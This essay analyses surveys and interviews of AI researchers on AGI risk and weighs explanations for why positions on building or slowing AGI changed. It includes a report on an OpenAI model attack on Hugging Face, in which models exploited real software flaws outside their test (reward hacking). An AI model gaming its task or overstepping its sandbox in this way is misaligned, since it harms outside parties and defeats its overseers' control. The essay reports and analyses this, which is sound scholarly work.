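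A less famous question in the 2023 survey matters more for the history of AGI's opponents. Respondents said what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. The assumption removes the fear of losing a race, which stops many people from supporting a slowdown in practice. Some of the 35% who preferred slower progress everywhere might therefore not have wanted their own country or employer to slow down alone.

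### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected to asking researchers for probabilities because they thought this treats respondents as prophets and hides their uncertainty. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and only 3% named a threat to human existence. 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

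The 3% does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, which is very high for a technology, and still worry more about fraud or propaganda because those are already happening.

The two teams have also disagreed about response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. AI Impacts counts only the people analysed, which gives 4%. That is the fairer figure to compare with the 15% AI Impacts reports for its own survey, but most of the people invited to each survey did not respond.

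The UCL team also asked whether AGI was inevitable. According to Tech Brew (2025), researchers who thought it was were more likely to favour fast development. This fits the build-first argument, though people who favour fast development may find it comforting to believe that nobody can stop it.

### The AAAI survey

In 2025, AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, published a survey of 475 people, most of them AI researchers, in its report on the future of the field. The survey came closer than the other surveys to addressing whether anyone should build AGI. Respondents were given a choice of priorities, and 77% preferred "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" while 23% preferred "the direct pursuit of AGI".

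That 77% chose an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI is weak evidence of opposition. The two options don't exclude each other, and few people would vote against an acceptable balance. The 77% could include people who think AGI is a mistaken goal, people who fear it, and people who want to build it carefully. Since 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, many may have seen its direct pursuit as a waste of effort.

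AAAI also asked about halting research aimed at AGI until people could control such systems fully and safely, and about 70% of respondents opposed this. Full control is a very strict condition, so a researcher who wanted to halt until a system passed some agreed tests might have opposed a halt that could last forever. Together, the answers suggest that most respondents would neither make AGI the field's main aim nor stop people from working on it.

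### Twenty-five interviews

Interviews can record the reasons for people's opinions, which surveys rarely do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, spending 40 to 60 minutes with each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, and nine were academics. The interviewers gave everyone the same definitions of the main terms as they came up, which avoids much of the usual confusion about meaning.

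Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The team invited 182 people, some of whom it found by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Because the group was chosen for its interest in the subject, the interviews cannot show how common this view is in the field. They do support Severin Field's statement in his newsletter, The Attack Surface, that self-improvement was "no longer safe to dismiss as promotional hype", since well-placed researchers took the idea seriously.

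Interview answers are also difficult to count. Field and colleagues say in their summary that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly keep AI that is good at research to themselves. In their detailed results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, and about a third gave a mixed answer.

Almost all the participants favoured more openness, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Several who feared automated research therefore did not want a firm rule against it. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers about explosive growth, so a study with more academics might have found less fear even if nobody had changed their mind.

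### Slowing or stopping

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, so the new result could be read as a sign that the field has changed its mind.

That may be true, and the summer's security incidents would have given people a reason. But "slowing or stopping" groups people who wanted six extra months of testing with people who wanted AGI never to exist. The 2023 question was also about all AI progress, while the newer result is about the frontier, where a slowdown would affect far fewer researchers. The comparison would be sound only if both surveys had asked similar people similarly worded questions.

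### When the average changes and nobody does

Even two surveys of the same field with identical questions can mislead, because the field's members change. If 40% of 1,000 researchers favour slowing down, and 1,000 newcomers arrive, 60% of whom favour it, overall support rises to 50% even if nobody has changed their mind.

| | Researchers | Favour slowing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
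| Newcomers | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Whole field afterwards | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Newcomers have raised the average by ten percentage points through a selection effect, although nobody has changed their mind. The average would have risen just as much without them if an argument or a frightening test result had changed the minds of 100 of the original researchers. Comparing the averages from two surveys would not show which of these had happened.

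Departures can lower the share of a group that favours slowing, even if nobody changes their mind. If 200 of the 400 people who favoured slowing had quit the original group of 1,000 in protest, support would have fallen from 40% to 25%, or 200 of the remaining 800. A staff survey at a frontier lab would therefore show less concern if the most worried staff followed Yoshua Bengio's advice to resign, however persuasive his letter had been.

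A survey's result can depend as much on who replies as on who is included in the group surveyed. Suppose that, of the original 1,000 researchers, a fifth of those who favour slowing down answer the survey but only a tenth of the others do. The survey gets 80 replies in favour and 60 against, which puts support for slowing down at 57% when the true figure is still 40%. Response rates in the real surveys are low enough for a difference like this to matter, which is why AI Impacts took so much care over its invitation.

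The AI field has grown quickly, so survey results can change without any individual researcher changing position. The share of AI Impacts respondents who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. Many researchers working in 2022 had not been in the field in 2016, so some of that rise probably reflects new arrivals, but how much can't be determined from the published percentages. In 2023 the survey expanded from two conferences to six publication venues, but AI Impacts found similar answers about extinction.

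Surveying the same people repeatedly shows whether individuals have moved their forecasts earlier or later. The Forecasting Research Institute does this monthly with a panel that, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier companies. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey wave of April and May 2026. Members can still drop out, however, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

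Panel surveys can still mislead if their questions are badly worded. One early survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked members what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best described what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the institute then reported the answers as the chance of each outcome. A member who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23% for "rapid", and the institute would report this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The panel's questions also mostly concern what AI will do and when, so they can document many changes in predicted dates, like Hassabis's, without revealing whether anyone has come to think that AGI should not be built.

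## Why positions changed: the competing explanations

Surveys, emails and court exhibits can show that a position changed, but seldom why. People on every side of the AGI debate have offered explanations, most often for their opponents' behaviour. The main explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When positions should change | In which direction | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
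| New evidence of what AI can do | Soon after surprising results | Towards caution if AI is stronger or harder to control than expected | Can be high |
| Competition | When rivals get close | Towards building, while asking everyone to slow down together | Low, since nobody has to act alone |
| Money and status | When someone's job, shares or reputation change | Towards whatever pays | None; the speaker gains |
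| Selection effects | After waves of hiring or resignation | Either, but only for a group's average | None for those who stay |
| Motivated reasoning | Late, well after the evidence | Towards whatever protects the speaker's self-image | Low |
| Publicity or favourable rules | Before launches, share sales and votes on bills | Towards louder warnings | None; the speaker gains |
| Shared ideology | When someone joins or leaves a community | Towards treating AGI as all-important | Low inside the community |

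What a speaker stands to lose by taking a position matters, because people seldom accept a loss to say something they don't believe. An explanation doesn't account for what a speaker did if it would have fitted the opposite equally well.

### New evidence about AI

Yoshua Bengio has described in detail how evidence changed his mind. He wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that he read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood its argument that people might lose control of advanced AI. He still thought research was on a good course, because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away.

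When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed because it had mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was plainly better at deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to give neural networks. He thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and training. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. He also accepted Geoffrey Hinton's argument that such a machine would soon surpass people, because computers share what they learn much faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits a second.

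Bengio therefore knew the argument by 2019 but changed his mind only after seeing the evidence, which he had by 2023. He wrote his account within months, so he probably remembered the order of events correctly, though he could still be wrong about his own reasons.

Connor Martin, a former American Treasury official, gave a similar explanation for the calls to slow down in September 2026. His analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, named three causes. OpenAI had "effectively lost control" of models that attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic had reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons. Warnings had also accumulated as more scientists spoke up and more people saw for themselves what AI could do. Goldstein's analysis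 for the Council, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, pointed to the "explosive advances" in Anthropic's own technology.

Six philosophers and computer scientists think this evidence shows nothing of the kind. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, were answering a paper by Alan Chan and others, including Hinton and Bengio, which predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. They argued roughly as follows:

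1. The chance of an AGI catastrophe is significant only if AGI is coming soon.
2. Nobody knows how to build AGI, or they would have done it already.
3. Companies are therefore counting on AI systems to work it out, and there is no evidence that they can.
4. So any rational estimate of the chance of catastrophe should be minuscule.

They are right that nobody has a precise plan for AGI, and that progress could stall for lack of good data, better chips or some discovery in cognitive science. But if nobody knows what it would take to build AGI, they can't be nearly certain that it is far away. Developers have also often produced abilities that they could not have specified. The draughts program that impressed Norbert Wiener beat the man who wrote it, and ChatGPT surprised Bengio.

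Hattiangadi and colleagues object to saying that the models "went rogue" in the Hugging Face attack, because the models had no intentions. OpenAI had trained them to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards, tested them on breaking into software, and left them running for weeks without enough supervision. When some tasks seemed impossible, the models exploited flaws in real software outside the test. This is reward hacking, in which a system completes a task in a way its designers did not intend. Hattiangadi and colleagues hold OpenAI fully responsible.

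OpenAI should take the blame, but blaming it offers little reassurance. Wiener and Russell feared machines that pursue a badly specified goal, whether or not those machines have intentions in the human sense. If a leading company was this careless with a model it knew to be persistent, it could be careless with a stronger one.

Hattiangadi and colleagues also oppose the race to AGI, but because of climate change, which they consider the larger threat. They expect AI to use 3% of the world's energy by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the extra demand.

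New evidence may have changed people's minds about AGI even if that evidence was weak. But people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Yann LeCun saw the same models as Yoshua Bengio and did not become more worried, because he expected engineers to get the safeguards right.

### Competition that no company can leave alone

Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. Anthropic had reasoned this way in June, when it thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but expected rivals to race ahead if only one company stopped (Pigman, 2026, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*).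 Benton blamed competition for making every frontier company underinvest in safety.

The prisoner's dilemma explains why company leaders ask for a joint slowdown while their companies keep building, and why, once rivals were close, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Dario Amodei within 24 hours of his first essay. The dilemma also explains this speed, because a company risks little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, as long as nobody has to go first.

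The leading companies were already competing hard in 2023, so competition does not explain why positions changed when they did. It can also explain anyone's conduct only with some assumption about how dangerous they think AI is. In Vincent Conitzer's model, when the dangers from separate projects add up, a developer that expected its own project to do it more harm than good would stay out whatever its rival did. A company that says competition leaves it no choice therefore implies that it finds the danger tolerable, or that its own project adds little to the danger.

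### Money, publicity and favourable rules

In October 2023 Andrew Ng and LeCun accused large AI companies of encouraging fear to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Two years later David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar accusation against Anthropic. Other critics see AGI talk mainly as advertising. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls companies' commercial language models "brilliant marketing" for the idea that much bigger advances are close. On this view, a warning that a product might take over the world can also advertise it by implying that it is powerful.

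The companies have something to gain. Martin noted that in September OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. But he thought the market gave them a strong incentive not to slow down. AI shares fell after the chief executives' statements, and Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. But Anthropic's shares rose on the day in November when it announced a training delay. The market's reaction therefore doesn't show whether warnings benefit the companies financially.

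Meta provides a better test, because two of its leaders took opposite positions. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported in July 2026 that Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' statement on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Days earlier, Meta had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in a letter supporting open models. Zuckerberg's view suits a company that backs open models, as the commercial explanation predicts, but his chief scientist's view does not. At least one of them, then, was not simply repeating what was good for Meta.

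If the theory about regulation is right, companies will support rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. Amodei's proposals fit this only in part. Large companies can afford compulsory testing and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, but the waiting period he wanted the law to require would mostly delay the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up. The theory also fits the timing of Altman's position poorly, because he first asked governments to regulate AI in March 2015, before OpenAI existed.

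When caution also benefits a company commercially, observers cannot infer its motive from the act. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws only to a group of large companies and organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) pointed out that this made the companies look like stewards and slowed down rivals who might copy the model. The magazine still thought it remarkable that a major AI company had held something back.

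China's government offered a similar explanation at the national level. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the September appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported. Amodei had warned that China taking the lead would be very dangerous for America and everyone else. His plan also kept the limits on chip sales to China, so Chinese officials had good reason to suspect that it was partly about preserving America's lead.

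President Trump objected to the same campaign because he thought slowing down would let China catch up. Each government feared that the plan would favour the other, and each had some reason to, since chip limits hold China back and slower American training helps it. The charge explains the terms of Amodei's plan better than why he wanted to slow down at all. An American who cared only about beating China would have kept the chip limits and continued training at full speed, as Trump preferred.

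### How expectations shape a technology

Sociologists who study expectations argue that when enough people believe a technology is coming, it attracts the money and talent that make it more likely to arrive. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applied this idea to AGI in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype is short-lived because people soon find out whether the product works. He defined "deep hype" as promises of a transformed civilisation that are too distant and vague to check now, which lets them hold investors' attention for years. He thinks fears of extinction also help, because they let investors present extreme risk-taking as a duty to humanity.

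This fits the early history of AGI companies better than their recent history. For years, investors could check little of DeepMind's 2010 plan to build the first AGI. Since then, companies have attached dates and tests to some of their promises, as OpenAI did with its plan for an automated researcher. Other promises, such as eternal prosperity, are still impossible to check.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Altman's was about a thousand words long and confident. Amodei's was about ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett found that they nevertheless did four things in common:

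- They distanced themselves from prophecy and then prophesied. Amodei criticised leaders who talk like prophets, then forecast a doubling of the human lifespan.
- They made AGI look like the next stage of history. Altman listed the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and put the "Intelligence Age" next.
- They admitted risks without letting the risks alter the forecast.
- They made the companies seem indispensable while hardly mentioning them as businesses.

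Barkett concluded that anyone who leads such a company will tend to write this way, whatever their personality. Investors and regulators give both men commercial reasons to do so, but Barkett thinks these are only part of the explanation. By writing these essays, the two leaders also create a role for themselves as guardians of humanity's future, and that role gives them some of the interests they appear to be defending.

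The comparison covers only two essays, and their authors are less independent than Barkett suggests. Amodei had commented on Altman's drafts in 2015 and later worked at OpenAI for years. Barkett also argued that such visions exclude a future in which AGI develops at a different pace. Two years later Amodei published two essays asking for a different pace, and Altman agreed that AI was progressing too fast. So being a chief executive does not determine what a person can say.

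Barkett's test for an admission of risk is still useful. An admission passes if it changes something that follows, for instance by narrowing a prediction or making room for a different outcome. Altman's single sentence about risk in 2024 fails, while Amodei's essay of November 2026 passes, though only modestly, because the danger it describes led Anthropic to put off training a model.

### Shared ideology

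In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why so many people want to build AGI. They pointed to a set of ideologies they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four hope that technology will transform humanity or carry it into space. Rationalism here means the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people in the distant future.

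Jaiswal (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL movements, through transhumanism, to early twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the movements still overlap in membership, share discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ, and have received tens of billions of dollars from rich supporters, including Elon Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz. The movements also foresee both a paradise and an apocalypse, which Gebru and Torres call "two sides of the same coin". In the movements' view, AGI will either solve all our problems or kill us, so whoever builds it must be the most important person in the world. Gebru and Torres argue that this lets companies call themselves safety organisations while selling unsafe products and gathering power.

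Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders find strange, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very odd. But Brennan argues that people can share assumptions without sharing an ideology, as Republicans and Democrats do when they agree about voting and free speech. Gebru and Torres apply the TESCREAL label to both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, because anyone who believed that AI might kill everyone within 30 years would put it ahead of climate change, whether or not they accepted longtermism.

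Yudkowsky's career supports Brennan. He was already a singularitarian in 2000, when he was racing to build a superintelligence, and he still expected machines to surpass people when he called for a halt. Because that expectation stayed the same, it can't by itself explain why his position changed. Torres left longtermism and became its best-known critic, yet according to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore reached similar policies from opposite philosophies.

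Gebru and Torres do better at explaining who took AGI seriously before 2015, when most researchers thought it too remote to discuss. Legg, Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and their early funders came largely from these circles. Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers test a product against its intended uses, and a system meant to do everything has no defined uses to test. This argument is a version of the wrong-goal objection and doesn't depend on anyone's ideology.

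*Whose Safety?* (2026) appears to give some support to their charge that companies use safety as a cover. It examined 2,182 papers on AI safety published between 2020 and 2025. About 72% of them concerned interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. The catastrophic risks that the field cites when making its case to the public were "almost absent", and only about 1% of the papers studied people.

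The research might well look like this if the warnings were only for show, but it might look much the same if they were sincere, because interpretability is one of the main ways researchers hope to catch a model with hidden aims. The count also covers only peer-reviewed papers, and people worried about extinction publish a great deal on forums and company websites.

### Who joins, who leaves and who keeps quiet

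Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how a community forms around these concerns. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes career advice from the same circles and ends up building language models at a company. Web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain the shared outlook. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave the community a large amount of money, and the community survived his company's bankruptcy.

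This is a selection effect at the point of hiring. A company that recruits from such a community will have worried staff from the beginning, even if nobody becomes more worried after joining. A long list of names is also weaker evidence when the people on it learned the subject on the same forums, because their assessments are not fully independent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that Ahmed and colleagues found the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked becoming a monoculture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

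Companies can also dismiss people. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Their open letter to the company's oversight committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing", which was popularised by the July statement that 394 OpenAI employees signed. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three denied leaking to the press and acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating, so their letter gives one side of a dispute.

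If OpenAI's staff are afraid to voice their worries, they will sound less worried for two reasons. Three worried people have left, and some of those who remain will keep their worries to themselves. That silence changes the group's stated positions without changing its membership or anyone's beliefs, and a public petition would not reveal it.

Selection alone does not explain the events of September 2026. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings before Jacob Coxon, but this time, as Nolan observed, important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon.

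### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means accepting weak arguments for what one wants to believe and demanding strong arguments for anything else. Bengio sees this in AI companies and in himself. He told Goldman that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, and that competition encourages them to see their work as beneficial. He said people do not even let themselves think things that "threaten who we think we are", and that he had done the same during his research career, as he also admitted in his October letter.

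This explains why Bengio took so long to worry, but not why he eventually did. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a second essay from 2023, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He told TIME that the experience was like learning you had been building a bomb after thinking all your life that you had acted well. Since he did not want to reach this conclusion, something stronger than his wishes must have led him to it.

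His later optimism, which he attributes to his own work at LawZero, is more open to suspicion because founders are motivated to believe in their own solutions. But he would probably also be optimistic if the solution were working.

Critics can accuse anyone of motivated reasoning. They can say that a researcher who dismisses the danger is protecting his life's work, or that one who warns of it enjoys being a prophet. Motivated reasoning explains a position only when there is evidence of what the researcher wanted to be true before he reached his conclusion. Bengio's case is especially useful because he recorded his wish in 2023.

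### Bengio and Anthropic compared

Bengio's new position went against his life's work, and Anthropic builds AI while warning about it. An explanation of both has to account for Bengio's change in early 2023, Anthropic's weaker promise of February 2026, and its calls later that year to slow down.

| Explanation | Bengio | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Fits the date and direction | Fits the calls to slow down, but not the weaker promise |
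| Competition | Does not fit; he had no rival to beat | Fits the weaker promise and the request that all companies slow down |
| Money and status | Fits poorly; the grants came later | Fits its growth, but not its delay in training |
| Selection effects | Cannot apply to one person | Possible, but nobody has published the figures needed |
| Motivated reasoning | Fits his long delay, but not his change | Fits its belief that it does most good by leading |
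| Publicity or favourable rules | Fits poorly; he had no product to sell | Fits the warnings, but not the weaker promise, which brought bad publicity |
| Shared ideology | Does not fit; he came from academic research | Fits its early interest in AGI, but not the changes |

New evidence is the only explanation that fits both cases well, though Anthropic's case also involves competition. The evidence gave the company more reason to want a slowdown, but it had rivals and so had a reason not to slow down much alone. This explains why it weakened its own promise in February and asked the whole industry to slow down in September.

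LawZero has received money from the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on existential risk. These grants may help to keep Bengio in his present position, but they can't explain why he adopted it, because he founded LawZero in 2025, two years after he changed his mind. Status could also be an explanation, since he became much better known to the public after 2023. But he was already one of the most cited scientists in the world and had more reputation to lose than most.

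Explanations that fit any behavior need stricter versions that can be tested. The theory that companies warn for publicity fits a company that issues warnings, and its supporters usually say that a company that issues none is reassuring its customers. Shared ideology has the same fault as an explanation when it covers both the people who want to stop AGI and the people who want to build it quickly. A stricter version of the publicity theory would predict that companies warn more before a share sale and never accept a serious disadvantage that rivals can avoid. Anthropic did issue warnings before its share sale. It also delayed training by six weeks when no rival had to, but this is only weak evidence against the theory because the delay set the company back so little.

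### What a motive can and can't settle

None of these explanations shows whether AGI is dangerous, because people's motives for making a claim don't determine whether it is true. A drug company wants its drug to work, but doctors run trials to find out whether it does. Similarly, Gebru and Torres could be right about where the desire for AGI came from, and AGI could still be dangerous, beneficial, or impossible.

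In Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres compares AGI companies to a neighbour who does chemistry at home and says his next experiment might cure cancer or might blow up the building. Torres argues that you should call the police even though the neighbour may be lying or deluded. Torres doubts that AGI will kill everyone, but still thinks that companies which say it might should prove their systems safe or stop.

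The example shows well why people should investigate a frightening claim before they have worked out the motive behind it. But it is seriously flawed as a rule for deciding whom to stop, because it punishes the neighbour for speaking. A chemist who ran the same experiment and said nothing would be left alone, and so would a company that denied all danger.

Motive does matter when people can't check a claim and have to take someone's word for it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then an insider warns you that it is. How far you should move depends on how likely the insider was to say so in either case. If *p* is the chance of a warning when the model is dangerous, and *q* the chance of one when it is safe, your new estimate is

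0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.9*q*).

With some invented values:

| The insider | *p* | *q* | Your new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Gains by warning | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 1% | 77% |

An insider who gains by warning would have given the same warning whether or not the model was dangerous, so the warning should neither raise nor lower an estimate of the danger. If critics show that a warning was good publicity, they give people a reason to ignore it as testimony, but not to think the model is safe. Coxon, who gave up shares that were about to vest, is closer to an insider who loses by warning.

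A speaker can deserve more trust on some subjects than on others. Bengio's alarm in 2023 went against his hopes and his reputation, so it is more credible than his confidence in LawZero's method. Anthropic's admission that its models had broken into other organisations' computers is easier to believe than its claim that the world is safer when Anthropic leads. Outsiders don't have to rely on either party's word where they can inspect the evidence themselves, as METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.
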